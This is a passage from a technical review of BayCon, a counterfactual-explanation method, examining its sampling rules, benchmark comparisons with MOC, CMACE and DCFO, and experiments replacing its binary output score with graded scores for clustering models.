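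BayCon then rounds each numerical feature to one of 100 equally wide bins, so two different values are at least 1% of the range apart. In the loan example, the steps are £1,000 of income, £500 of debt and 0.2 years in the job. The rounding prevents the search from returning many counterfactuals that differ only in their decimals.

However, it usually changes only some of the features. It first draws how many to change, with each number twice as likely as the next. For the loan model's four features, the probabilities are 53% for one change, 27% for two, 13% for three and 7% for four. Even with many features, the average is only about two. This bias toward few changes matters most when there are many features, because S_f then penalizes extra changes only weakly. One more changed feature lowers S_f by 0.25 in the loan model but by only 0.008 in a dataset with 125 features.

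The limit applies to each sampling step, so changes can accumulate. A neighbour of c1 with a different debt differs from x in two features. Users can set a maximum number of changed features, hold features such as age constant and forbid impossible values such as half a room. If the loan applicant's income has to stay at 40, the best remaining option is to pay off the debt and stay in the job for six more years, which scores 0.41.

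These rules account for much of BayCon's success on easy problems. If every feature is equally likely to change, about one in 27 of the uniformly random loan candidates is an approved application that changes only income. Romashov and colleagues did not test the sampling rules without the forest, so we can't tell from their results how much Bayesian optimisation adds. This matters because queries to their models are fast, unlike the slow functions that Frazier had in mind. When a query takes a fraction of a millisecond, refitting a forest can take longer than running the queries it saves.

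#### When it checks plausibility

F has no separate factor for plausibility. Romashov and colleagues treat closeness to x as one way to encourage plausibility, but closeness doesn't guarantee it. The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) filter checks plausibility only after the search. If the best-scoring candidates lie in a sparse region, BayCon may sample around them for many rounds and then delete the results.

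### The comparison with MOC

Romashov and colleagues compared BayCon with MOC, the evolutionary search, on three classification and three regression datasets. On each dataset, they explained a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM). For each classification dataset, they explained ten instances three times each, for 30 runs. For each regression dataset, they took three instances, with low, middle and high outputs, and four target ranges, and repeated each combination three times, for 36 runs. Every run had a 15-minute limit. They also tried a brute-force search, but it produced explanations only for Diabetes, the classification dataset with the fewest features.

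| Dataset | Type | Features | BayCon, seconds | MOC, seconds | BayCon, results | MOC, results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | classification | 8 | 3.5 | 80.7 | 398 | 58 |
| Kc2 | classification | 22 | 9.0 | 192.1 | 2,529 | 45 |
| Biodeg | classification | 41 | 13.2 | 302.7 | 1,138 | 100 |
| Bike | regression | 10 | 4.7 | 47.6 | 1,446 | 78 |
| House Sales | regression | 21 | 26.2 | did not finish | 1,723 | none |
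| Tecator | regression | 125 | 83.3 | 429.1 | 42,949 | 3 |
| Reported average | | | 23.3 | 210.4 | 8,363 | 47 |

BayCon was clearly faster than MOC. MOC's average time excludes the House Sales dataset, on which it ran out of time. BayCon's average includes that dataset and drops to 22.7 seconds without it. Romashov and colleagues thought MOC probably ran out of time because of the dataset's size, 21,613 rows. Part of the speed gap may come from the software, since BayCon runs in Python and MOC's official version runs in R.

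The times to the first result are less reliable. BayCon averaged 0.18 seconds, but Romashov and colleagues only estimated MOC's times, by dividing its total time by its number of results. They considered this generous to MOC, but it may not be, because an evolutionary search could find a valid candidate in its first generation and spend the rest of the time improving it. MOC's reported average of 3.16 seconds is also inconsistent with its figures for the five datasets, which average 34 seconds, mainly because of the 155.5 seconds on Tecator.

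BayCon returns more results than MOC because it includes many neighbours of its best candidates, whereas MOC returns only candidates that no other candidate dominates. The higher count is therefore little evidence of better quality. Few applicants would want 42,949 explanations, and Romashov and colleagues left choosing among them to future work.

They compared quality using the three factors of BayCon's score. Each cell gives the mean for BayCon and then for MOC:

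| Data and model | S_y | S_f | S_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, forest | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.94 / 0.89 |
| Diabetes, SVM | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| Kc2, forest | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Kc2, SVM | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.81 |
| Biodeg, forest | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Biodeg, SVM | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
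| Bike, forest | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.69 | 0.98 / 0.69 |
| Bike, SVM | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 0.65 |
| Tecator, forest | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.93 |
| Tecator, SVM | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.92 |

BayCon's explanations changed fewer features throughout. The figures work out to an average of 1.3 changed features for BayCon and 2.4 for MOC on the Diabetes forest, and 2.9 and 7.3 on the Kc2 SVM. BayCon's explanations were also at least as close to the original in every row, although the differences on Biodeg were tiny.

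The set-up gave BayCon an advantage, though. To compare equal numbers, Romashov and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring results from whichever method returned more, which was nearly always BayCon. On Diabetes, they compared a small selection of BayCon's results with almost everything MOC returned. MOC also favours explanations near real data points, even if they are farther from the original instance, but the comparison doesn't measure plausibility. The statistical tests are also weaker than they look. Most differences in S_f and S_x have p-values below 0.001, but the tests treat each explanation as independent, even though the 1,002 explanations from each method for the Diabetes forest concern only ten instances.

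### Regression results that miss the target

BayCon's mean S_y is 1.00 in every classification row but below 1 in three of the regression rows above. On House Sales, which has no MOC results, it is 0.46 for the forest and 0.47 for the SVM. S_y is never below 0 and is 1 whenever the prediction is in the target range, so a mean of 0.46 implies that at least 54% of the explanations for the forest missed the range. Likewise, at least 28% missed it for the Bike SVM. For the Tecator SVM, essentially none of the 20 explanations can have scored 1, because their mean is 0.67 with a reported standard deviation of 0.02.

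Multiplication is the likely cause, because a high S_x and S_f can make up for a prediction outside the range. In the bike example, with ten features and a target of 4,500 to 5,000, one candidate reaches 4,600 by changing three features, at a Gower distance of 0.10. It scores 0.90 × 1 × 0.70 = 0.63. Another changes one feature, at a distance of 0.03, and reaches only 4,300. Its S_y is 0.85, so it scores 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.74 and ranks higher even though it misses the target.

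This can't happen with a hard score, because any miss makes the whole product 0. When a product includes a graded score, a separate check is therefore needed to confirm that the final candidates reach the target. MOC also grades this goal, but its results in the comparison have a mean S_y of 1.00 everywhere.

### Tests by other researchers

*DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) tested BayCon on a harder problem. The model to be explained was LOF, used to label each point as an outlier or normal, and the task was to find the smallest change that would make an outlier normal. LOF's score jumps whenever a point's nearest neighbours change, which makes it difficult for gradient methods to handle. DiCE and FACE failed to produce valid counterfactuals.

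BayCon's average validity across 50 datasets was 0.84. Moving each outlier to the position of the nearest normal point did slightly better, at 0.88, but BayCon's valid counterfactuals were generally closer to the original. A genetic algorithm designed for outliers reached only 0.38. Amico and colleagues' own method, DCFO, reached 1.00 and found closer counterfactuals than BayCon, but it uses LOF's internal structure, so it can't explain other models. BayCon's results varied widely between datasets. It explained every outlier in many of them but only 15% of those in the Ionosphere data. When some features had to stay fixed, BayCon's validity fell to 0.73 and DCFO's to 0.87.

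The same tests cast doubt on Romashov and colleagues' claim that BayCon produces more diverse explanations than earlier methods. Romashov and colleagues based that claim on the number of results, whereas Amico and colleagues measured the distances between ten counterfactuals for each outlier. BayCon's ten closest counterfactuals were the least diverse of the sets compared, and ten chosen at random from its results were about as diverse as the genetic algorithm's. In *CMACE*, Yin and Yang (2024) report that their own black-box method, which uses a different evolutionary search, significantly outperforms BayCon.

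## What a binary score leaves out

BayCon gives a classification candidate an output score of 1 or 0 even when the classifier also returns a probability. Spagnol and colleagues argued that such a score leaves the search without guidance when the explained instance is far from its target. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A label carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less.
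2. All failures get the same score, so a near miss looks no better than a hopeless candidate.
3. All successes get the same output score, so only the other criteria can order them.
4. In a product, an output score of 0 makes the whole score 0. A surrogate model fitted only to failures then can't rank new candidates.

All four are true of BayCon. How much they matter depends on which candidates a method queries and what it does with the labels.

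### The information in one label

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a candidate succeeds with probability q, its label carries on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. This is 1 bit at q = 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. When 99 out of 100 candidates fail, another failure is hardly news.

The loan model approves about a third of all possible applications, so the label of a random application carries 0.93 bits of information on average. Counterfactual searches such as Growing Spheres get less information per label because they mostly query candidates close to x, where approvals are rare.

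A search that makes n queries gets back n binary labels. These can form at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the search can end at no more than 2ⁿ different loan applications. If any of the 216,000 applications could be the best one, the search needs at least 18 queries to find it. If each label has only a 1% chance of being an approval, the search needs at least about 220 queries on average.

A probability can carry much more information than a binary label. Someone who knows that the loan model puts a weighted sum, z, through a sigmoid can recover the whole formula from five probabilities, whereas five labels would leave an enormous number of possible formulas. The probability p at x gives z = log(p / (1 − p)), and changing each of the four features in turn gives its weight. Finding the nearest counterfactual is then simple arithmetic.

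### A surrogate that has seen only failures

Before BayCon's first success, every score in its forest's training data is 0. Every tree then predicts 0 for every candidate, so the spread of the predictions and the expected improvement are also 0. An application with an income of 72 therefore gets the same expected improvement as one with an income of 10.

Until BayCon finds a success, its random forest therefore has nothing to guide the search with, and it samples at random. If 1% of its samples succeed, it needs 100 queries on average to find the first success, and about one run in a hundred will still have found none after 460 queries. On easy problems such as the loan example, the delay is short.

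Part of the problem comes from using a forest. A Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0 would also predict 0 everywhere after a run of failures, but the spread of its predictions would grow with distance from the inputs already tried. Expected improvement would then steer the search towards unexplored regions, although nothing would indicate which region was closer to approval.

### The loan candidates with a graded product

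The simplest fix is to replace the hard score in BayCon's product with a graded one. The table compares the hard score with two graded scores: the closeness of the probability p to the interval [0.5, 1], which resembles BayCon's regression score, and p itself.

| | p | S_x × S_f | F, hard score | F, closeness | F, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (income 73) | 0.51 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.351 |
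| c2 (income 80) | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.436 |
| c3 (income 65, debt 4) | 0.73 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.313 |
| c4 (income 71) | 0.47 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.644 | 0.325 |
| c5 (income 45) | 0.10 | 0.741 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.074 |

Both graded versions give the failed candidates different scores. c4 now scores far above c5, so a search can continue from c4 rather than c5, and a forest fitted to these scores can learn from the differences before the first approval.

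The probability also changes the order of the successes. c2 ranks above c1 because its approval is less marginal and it is only slightly farther away. The highest-scoring whole-number application under this version has an income of 100, the maximum, with a score of 0.574. Raising income from 73 to 100 lowers S_x by only 7%, while p rises from 0.51 to 0.90, so maximizing the product gives an income 27 higher than necessary. Closeness avoids this because it is 1 for every approved candidate.

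But both graded versions put c4, which the model refuses, above c3, which it approves. BayCon's regression results have the same fault.

### Checking validity first

A scoring rule can use the probability for failures without letting any of them overtake a success. *GeCo* (2021), which describes a genetic search, uses this one, where lower is better:

score = d(x, x′) if p > 0.5

score = d(x, x′) + 1 + (1 − p) otherwise

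The distance is at most 1, so the added 1 puts every counterfactual ahead of every failure. With Gower distance, c1 scores 0.083, c2 scores 0.100 and c3 scores 0.143, while c4 and c5 score 1.61 and 1.91. The search can still build on c4 rather than c5, but it can't return c4 in place of c3. By default, it stops only when its five best candidates are all counterfactuals and have stayed in the top five for two consecutive generations.

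This removes both the ties among failures and the main defect of the graded product. It still ranks the successes by distance, exactly as a hard score would.

### Whether the successes need a grade

There is a good case for letting c1, c2 and c3 tie on the output score if that score represents the decision. The applicant wants to know what would have led to approval, and the bank lends the same amount at p = 0.51 as at p = 0.73. The overall scores still differ because they include distance and sparsity, which are the criteria an explanation is supposed to satisfy. The third premise is therefore weak as a complaint about ranking.

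However, ordering successful counterfactuals by distance tends to put the most marginal ones first, since the nearest counterfactual is always at the boundary. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) points out that small shifts in a model's parameters can move the boundary and make earlier counterfactuals useless. Suppose the bank retrains the loan model and the constant changes from −4 to −4.05. c1's z falls from 0.04 to −0.01, so its label changes to refused, while c2 and c3 are still approved. Before the retraining, all three had the same label, and c1 ranked first by distance.

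*Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) raises another problem with relying on distance. When a distance-based search resembles an adversarial attack, many of the changes it finds cross the boundary without being meaningful. A probability may help by giving some idea of the margin, but it is less help in identifying meaningful changes, because an adversarial attack can also push a score far past the threshold.

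### Turning labels into distances

Several labels along a line can measure an input's distance to the decision boundary in that direction, even though each label is binary. Bisection starts with one refused input and one approved input and queries the point halfway between them. That point then replaces the end that has the same label, so each query halves the gap.

For the loan applicant, start with an income of 40, which the model refuses, and 100, which it approves. Using whole numbers, the queries are:

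| Income queried | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | refuse | 70 and 100 |
| 85 | approve | 70 and 85 |
| 77 | approve | 70 and 77 |
| 73 | approve | 70 and 73 |
| 71 | refuse | 71 and 73 |
| 72 | refuse | 72 and 73 |

Six labels are enough to find c1, which is also the best whole-number application under BayCon's hard score. Each label gives close to one bit of information because the midpoint is about as likely to be approved as refused. The figure of 0.08 bits therefore applies to a search that queries candidates unlikely to be approved, and a method that chooses its queries well can learn much more from each yes-or-no answer.

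Bisection can also distinguish between the failed candidates. Searching towards an income of 100, it finds the boundary 1.5 away from c4 and 27.5 away from c5. We can therefore use labels to identify c4 as the near miss, but this takes several queries per candidate instead of one.

Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, built a complete method from this idea. They pair correctly classified data points from opposite classes, bisect the line between each pair to find a boundary point, and return the boundary point nearest to x. Ten labels locate the boundary to within a thousandth of a line's length. The same boundary points can be reused for everyone who needs an explanation, without repeating the bisection.

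Sin and Toutounchian compared their bisection method, which uses only labels, with a gradient-based implementation of Wachter and colleagues' loss, using both to explain neural networks. On a toy dataset with two features, the average L2 distances from x to the counterfactual were almost equal, at 1.53 for bisection and 1.51 for gradients. With 20 features, they were 2.20 and 0.89. Sin and Toutounchian attribute the gap to having too few boundary points. In 20 dimensions, a line between two random people is unlikely to cross the boundary near the point closest to x, and bisecting the line more precisely doesn't help.

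Bisection also did better than DiCE's three gradient-free search methods. With a logistic regression model on the 20-feature data, its average distance was 5.40, against 10.16 for the best of the three. But Sin and Toutounchian compared the distance of the nearest counterfactual their method found for each person with the average distance of five from DiCE, which is designed to spread its results out.

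Bisection also needs an approved input to start from, and it can't find a midpoint between categories such as renting and owning. Sin and Toutounchian treat categories as ordinary numbers during the search, then usually discard boundary points whose categories differ from those of x.

### How few labels can be enough

*A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) derives how many labels a search needs if the model is monotone. The loan model is monotone because more income, more years in a job and owning a home can only help an applicant, while more debt can only hurt.

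In such a model, one label can determine many others. Suppose a search queries a home owner with an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 20 years in the job, and the model refuses the application. It must then also refuse everyone who earns 40 or less and owes 20 or more, whatever their housing and job history. That single refusal rules out about 53,000 applications, a quarter of the total.

Blanc and colleagues measure distance by the number of changed features. Their algorithm finds a counterfactual with the fewest possible changes, with high probability, using

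S^O(Δ) × log d

label queries. Here d is the number of features, and Δ is the number of changes in the sparsest counterfactual. S is the model's sensitivity: for each input, count the features that could flip the label on their own, and take the largest count. The notation O(Δ) means that the exponent grows at most in proportion to Δ.

The obvious alternative is to try every change to one feature, then every change to two, and so on, which takes d^O(Δ) queries. The algorithm needs far fewer queries if a model has many features but few of them can flip any one decision. It treats the model as a huge decision tree and uses labels to work out only the branches near the one that x follows.

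The simplest example from Blanc and colleagues shows why changing one feature at a time is wasteful. Suppose a model has 1,000 yes-or-no features, all set to "no" for the applicant, and a "yes" on one unknown feature brings approval. Switching features on one at a time takes about 500 queries on average. A search could instead switch on 500 at once. If the model approves, the decisive feature is among those 500; if not, it is among the rest. Repeatedly halving the candidates this way finds it in ten queries. Blanc and colleagues proved that, in this example, any search in which each query differs from an earlier one by a single feature needs a number of queries proportional to the number of features. Both searches get only labels, so the extra queries come from changing so few features at a time.

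Their second example is much harder to search using only labels. Suppose that 20 features matter and that the model approves anyone with a particular secret set of three, or with any four or more. There are 1,140 possible sets of three, and each refusal eliminates at most one, so a search needs at least 569 queries for an even chance of finding the right one. A probability that rose with each correct feature would reveal all three after 20 queries. But a graded score helps a search only where it varies among refused inputs, so a probability that stayed flat until the set was complete would be no better than the label.

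These guarantees cover only monotone models, and Blanc and colleagues left other measures of distance to future work. Artelt and colleagues proved hardness results for neural networks and sums of trees, and these apply to Wachter and colleagues' objective, which already includes a graded loss. Grading the output can make typical searches easier, but the worst cases remain hard.

### A binary penalty that works well

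The strongest practical evidence in favour of binary scores is CMACE, the evolutionary method by Yin and Yang. Its loss is

loss(x′) = d(x, x′) + d_max if the label is unchanged

loss(x′) = d(x, x′) if the label changes

where d_max is the largest distance among the training examples that already have the desired label. The output enters only as a yes or no.

On its own, this loss would guide a search badly. It penalises all failures equally, so it ranks them by distance alone, with those that have made the least progress first. It ranks c5 above c4, and the unchanged application above both. A search that began among failures would drift back towards x.

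CMACE avoids this by starting among successes. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by loss, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones and adjusts its shape to match the directions that worked. To choose the first centre, it averages the training examples that have the desired label, with weights

wᵢ ∝ e^(−(pᵢ − 0.5)² / 2σ²)

Examples close to the threshold get the most weight. With σ = 0.2, an approved applicant with p = 0.55 gets 12 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. CMACE's loss is binary, but its starting point depends on graded output, so the method doesn't use labels alone.

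Yin and Yang compared CMACE with BayCon on four datasets, after removing categorical features, and explained every test instance. Each cell gives the mean distance for BayCon, then for CMACE. The last column shows how many instances BayCon found no counterfactual for, in the same model order.

| Data (instances) | Logistic regression | Neural network | SVM | BayCon failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
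| Heloc (3,138) | 0.349 / 0.113 | 0.424 / 0.246 | 0.494 / 0.422 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Wine (1,470) | 0.276 / 0.200 | 0.274 / 0.204 | 0.314 / 0.219 | 3, 0, 17 |
| Compas (1,852) | 0.151 / 0.123 | 0.132 / 0.110 | 0.126 / 0.106 | 9, 1, 6 |
| Shopping (3,699) | 0.266 / 0.064 | 0.079 / 0.010 | 0.114 / 0.068 | 16, 3, 46 |

CMACE found a counterfactual for every instance, and its mean distance was shorter than BayCon's in all 12 comparisons. Its counterfactual was closer for 56% of instances with the Heloc SVM and for more than 85% in each of the other 11. Yin and Yang call the measure Gower distance, which is an average over features, but the values look more like sums. If they were averages, BayCon would have moved each of Heloc's 23 features by a third of its range on average. Both methods use the same measure, so this doesn't affect which is closer.

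The test favours CMACE in one respect, because it doesn't measure how many features each method changes. CMACE minimises only distance, while BayCon is also designed to change few features.

BayCon's failures are better evidence about binary scores than its distances are. If the search often got stuck after a run of zeros, BayCon would regularly return nothing. Its highest failure rate was 1.2% (46 of 3,699 instances), on the Shopping SVM, so random sampling almost always found a first success on these models.

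CMACE also did well against FOCUS, a method for tree-based models that replaces their jumps with smooth curves and follows the gradient. CMACE's mean distance was shorter in 22 of 24 comparisons and equal in the other two. So a binary penalty with a good optimiser and a good starting point can beat a graded method that uses the model's internal structure. But Yin and Yang didn't compare the number of queries, where a lack of information should show up first.

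Starting a search from known counterfactuals also has a weakness. *GeCo* discusses CERTIFAI, an older genetic search whose initial population consists entirely of counterfactuals. The GeCo team built their own version, which started from approved records in the dataset, and its quality varied widely between instances. For some people, the data contained no approved record that satisfied the constraints, such as a rule that age may not decrease.

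### Modelling the output instead of the score

A method can keep a yes-or-no definition of success and still use the probability by fitting the surrogate to the probability instead of the final score. Spooner and colleagues proposed this design in June 2021, a year before *BayCon*, and it applies to classification as well as regression.

In the loan example, suppose a search has queried x, c5 and c4, with incomes of 40, 45 and 71. All three have a hard score of 0, so a forest fitted to those scores predicts 0 everywhere. But their values of z still differ, at −2.6, −2.2 and −0.12. These values increase linearly with income and would reach zero at 72.5, so the three failed queries are enough to locate the boundary exactly.

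The choice of output matters too. A straight line through the probabilities at incomes of 40 and 45 (0.069 and 0.100) wouldn't reach 0.5 until an income of about 110, so a surrogate needs to follow the curve of the sigmoid or work with z directly.

If the surrogate predicts z with mean μ and spread σ, the chance of approval is Φ(μ/σ). Before the first success, the expected improvement in BayCon's hard-scored product is S_x × S_f × Φ(μ/σ), ignoring the small exploration constant. If the surrogate's means are correct and its spread is 0.5, an income of 75 has an expected improvement of 0.684 × 0.66 = 0.45, while an income of 50 has about 0.0001. BayCon's forest would give both incomes 0.

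Spooner and colleagues tested the two designs on the Adult income data. They took people under 30 to whom a logistic regression model gave at least a 90% chance of a high income, and looked for changes that would lower that chance to 50%. The search that modelled the output reached the highest score of the four methods they tried, after a few queries. Random search came closer to the 50% target than ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the derived score, so the surrogate made that search worse.

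The derived score in that test was graded and peaked at the target, so replacing a hard score with a graded one does not guarantee a better search.

Keeping the outputs also helps answer later questions. If the loan applicant next asks what would have produced a probability of 0.8, the three stored values of z are as useful as before. Stored hard scores for the 0.5 threshold would show only that all three are also below 0.8.

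*ACE* applies the same principle to classifiers. It treats the label as a thresholded smooth hidden function and fits a Gaussian process to that function. If the model returns only labels, a method has to estimate such a function from them, and the estimate is least reliable where every label so far has been the same.

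## An experiment with hard and graded scores in BayCon

Spagnol and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the hard score limits BayCon. They replaced only the output score, S_y, and kept BayCon's search, distance measure and preference for few changes. However, they were explaining clustering models, not classifiers.

### Clusters without probabilities

Clustering groups similar records without using labels. A wine company might cluster its customers and send premium offers to one group. A customer outside that group could ask what would have put them in it. In Spagnol and colleagues' example, the answer might be buying wine from the company's own store instead of a local winery.

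The k-means algorithm assigns each record to the cluster with the nearest centre, which is the average of the cluster's members. It outputs a cluster number with no probability. Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim (2026) explain in *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* that fuzzy clustering instead gives each record a degree of membership between 0 and 1 for every cluster, and mixture models give it a probability for every cluster.

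Many clustering algorithms can't assign a new record to a cluster without running again on the whole dataset. This is a problem for BayCon, which has to evaluate new records throughout its search.

### Three replacements for the hard score

For k-means, Spagnol and colleagues used the candidate's distance from the centre of the target cluster:

S_y = 1 − (d(x′, C) − min) / (max − min)

C is the centre, and min and max are the distances from C to the cluster's nearest and furthest members. Negative results become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

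Suppose the members of the target cluster are between 1 and 5 units from its centre. A candidate 4 units away scores 0.25, and one 2 units away scores 0.75. But candidates 6 and 8 units away both score 0, so a search that starts farther out still gets no guidance until it comes within 5 units. Scaling by the explained instance's distance from the centre, much as BayCon does for regression, would avoid this.

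The score also doesn't determine whether a candidate has succeeded. The candidate 4 units away belongs to the target cluster if every other centre is further away, but not if another centre is 3 units away.

The second replacement is for HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions at several scales and leaves records in sparse regions unassigned as outliers. One implementation can estimate where a new record would fall in the existing hierarchy of clusters and the probability that it belongs to each one. The probability for the target cluster is used as S_y.

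The third replacement works with any clustering algorithm because it trains a classifier to imitate the clusters:

1. **Choose prototypes.** From each cluster, select records whose distribution resembles that of the data as closely as possible.
2. **Add criticisms.** These are records from regions that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, the method takes a record's average similarity to the data and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. A record with averages of 0.30 and 0.10 gets 0.20, which means there are too few prototypes near it.
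3. **Train the classifier.** It learns from these records and their cluster labels, then labels further records itself and learns from those too. Its probability for the target cluster becomes S_y.

Spagnol and colleagues used 20% of each cluster, with four prototypes for every criticism, so a cluster of 100 records supplies 16 prototypes and 4 criticisms. They wanted to avoid giving the explainer the whole dataset, partly for privacy. The classifier is an ensemble of randomised decision trees, and its score can also be flat, because S_y is 0 wherever no tree assigns the target cluster any probability.

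### Runs with at least one explanation

The experiment used five datasets. HDBSCAN clustered two of them, k-means++ (k-means with a more careful choice of starting centres) clustered another two, and both algorithms clustered the Wine data. For each of the six combinations of dataset and algorithm, Spagnol and colleagues drew five records from each of the two largest clusters and searched for counterfactuals in the other of the two. They ran each search three times, for a total of 30 runs per combination, each limited to 15 minutes.

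This table gives the share of runs that found at least one counterfactual:

| Data | Algorithm | Features | Hard score | Score specific to the algorithm | Classifier's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | k-means++ | 8 | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Biodeg | k-means++ | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wine | k-means++ | 13 | 77% | 100% | 90% |
| Customer | HDBSCAN | 25 | 63% | 77% | 100% |
| Churn | HDBSCAN | 19 | 57% | 80% | 67% |
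| Wine | HDBSCAN | 13 | 93% | 97% | 100% |

Both kinds of graded score did better than the hard score on every dataset except Biodeg, where every run succeeded. In total, 137 of 180 runs succeeded with the hard score, 163 with the algorithm-specific scores and 164 with the classifier's probability. Spagnol and colleagues report an improvement of 33 percentage points on Diabetes, but the increase from 67% to 90% is 23 points.

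The number of features doesn't explain where the hard score did poorly, since Biodeg has the most. The size of the target may matter more. Biodeg's two largest clusters have 412 and 407 records, while Churn's have 497 and 74. On the Customer data, HDBSCAN classed half of all records as outliers, so a candidate that leaves its original cluster can easily end up in none. But Wine's HDBSCAN clusters are also unequal, at 119 and 21 records, yet the hard score succeeded there in 93% of runs.

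The classifier didn't need many examples. When Spagnol and colleagues reduced the share of representative records from 20% to 5%, the success rate fell from 100% to 87% on Customer and from 90% to 87% on Diabetes. It rose from 90% to 93% on Wine with k-means++ and stayed the same for the other three combinations of dataset and clustering method. In the smaller HDBSCAN cluster in Wine, 5% is about one record.

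### Distance, changed features and time

The extra explanations weren't noticeably worse. The average S_f, the share of unchanged features, stayed within 0.02 of the hard score's average in every comparison. The average S_x, which is 1 minus the Gower distance, stayed within 0.01 in all but one. For the HDBSCAN membership score on Wine, it was 0.90 against the hard score's 0.96, so the average distance was 0.10 instead of 0.04. This may be a misprint, because Spagnol and colleagues write that the graded scores did not sacrifice closeness at all.

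These averages can include only runs that found a counterfactual. The hard score probably succeeded on the easier cases, so it is slightly more impressive than it looks that the graded score matches its averages.

The times are mixed. Each cell below gives the average seconds to the first counterfactual, then to the best one:

| Data | Hard score | Score specific to the algorithm | Classifier's probability |
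|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 3.2 / 5.3 | 1.3 / 2.2 | 1.5 / 3.0 |
| Biodeg | 1.1 / 7.0 | 0.6 / 7.1 | 0.6 / 7.9 |
| Wine, k-means++ | 2.7 / 3.6 | 1.6 / 2.9 | 5.5 / 8.5 |
| Customer | 21.0 / 23.9 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 3.9 / 8.9 |
| Churn | 8.1 / 9.1 | 17.7 / 21.0 | 5.3 / 7.7 |
| Wine, HDBSCAN | 0.7 / 3.0 | 5.1 / 8.1 | 1.4 / 13.0 |

BayCon found a first counterfactual sooner with graded scores than with hard scores in 8 of 12 comparisons, and the best counterfactual sooner in 6 of 12. On Wine, the hard score was faster than the classifier's probability with both algorithms and faster than HDBSCAN's membership score, but slower than the k-means distance score.

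Individual runs varied a lot. On Churn, the time to a first counterfactual with the membership score had a mean of 17.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 26.9. The times to the best counterfactual are also hard to compare because each method ranks counterfactuals by its own score. Spagnol and colleagues don't report the number of queries, which would better measure how much each answer helps the search.

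### How much 30 runs can show

On Diabetes, 20 of 30 runs with the hard score found an explanation, compared with 27 of 30 with each graded score. If all the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But the three runs on each record are not independent, because a record that is hard to explain once is likely to be hard again. In the extreme case where all three runs always have the same outcome, each method has only ten independent observations, and a result of 7 against 9 out of 10 would be weak evidence of a difference.

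The Customer result is much stronger. With independent runs, 19 against 30 successes would arise by chance about 3 times in 10,000.

The consistency across datasets is also some evidence for the graded scores, which did better on all five combinations where the two kinds of score differed. If neither kind had an advantage, five independent differences would all go in the same direction one time in 16. However, Wine appears twice, and its two results are not fully independent.

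The count of explained runs may also be too high. Spagnol and colleagues don't describe a separate check that candidates found with graded scores belonged to the target cluster, and BayCon's graded regression score often ranked candidates highly even though they missed the target. If some of the counted candidates were only close to the target cluster, the gains are overstated. Reporting the actual cluster assignment of every returned candidate would settle this.

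The experiment also provides little evidence about ranking. One argument for graded scores was that they could rank candidates already inside the target cluster, but the main result records only whether a run found any. There was no user study, which Spagnol and colleagues list as a limitation, so nobody judged whether a candidate nearer the cluster's centre made a better explanation than one just inside its edge.

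### Whether the result applies to classifiers

The k-means results may be closer to ordinary classification than they seem. Karra, Vardakas and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*, show that choosing between two k-means clusters is equivalent to using a linear classifier. If m_s is the centre of the original cluster and m_t the centre of the target cluster, a candidate belongs to the target when

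(m_t − m_s)ᵀ x′ > ½ (|m_t|² − |m_s|²)

Like the loan model, this rule compares a weighted sum with a threshold. With one feature and centres at 30 and 70, the rule becomes 40x′ > 2,000, so the boundary is at x′ = 50.

Because of the same equivalence, finding the nearest point on the boundary doesn't require a search. Vardakas, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering*, derive a formula for it and calculate each answer in under a millisecond. With more than two clusters, that point may belong to a third cluster, so Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim look for the nearest point in the target cluster's region. Neither method optimises BayCon's full score, but because they exist, the k-means half of the experiment is more useful as a test of scoring than as a practical tool.

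Graded scores are likely to help with classifiers too, because BayCon's surrogate has the same difficulty learning from a run of zeros whether they come from a clustering model or a classifier. Classifiers often output a probability already, so there is no need to choose representative records or train a second model. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, that probability always agrees with the label, unlike the distance to a cluster's centre.

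The main reason for doubt is that the hard score leaves less room for improvement on classifiers. It failed in 24% of the clustering runs, but in Yin and Yang's tests on two-class problems, BayCon failed on at most 1.2% of instances. With only two classes, an input that leaves one must enter the other, whereas a record that leaves its cluster may enter a third cluster or become an outlier. The gains are therefore more likely to carry over to classifiers with many classes or a rare target class than to a typical loan model. They also depend on the probability changing on the way to the counterfactual, and it barely changes if the classifier is almost certain about every refused application.

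### Later work

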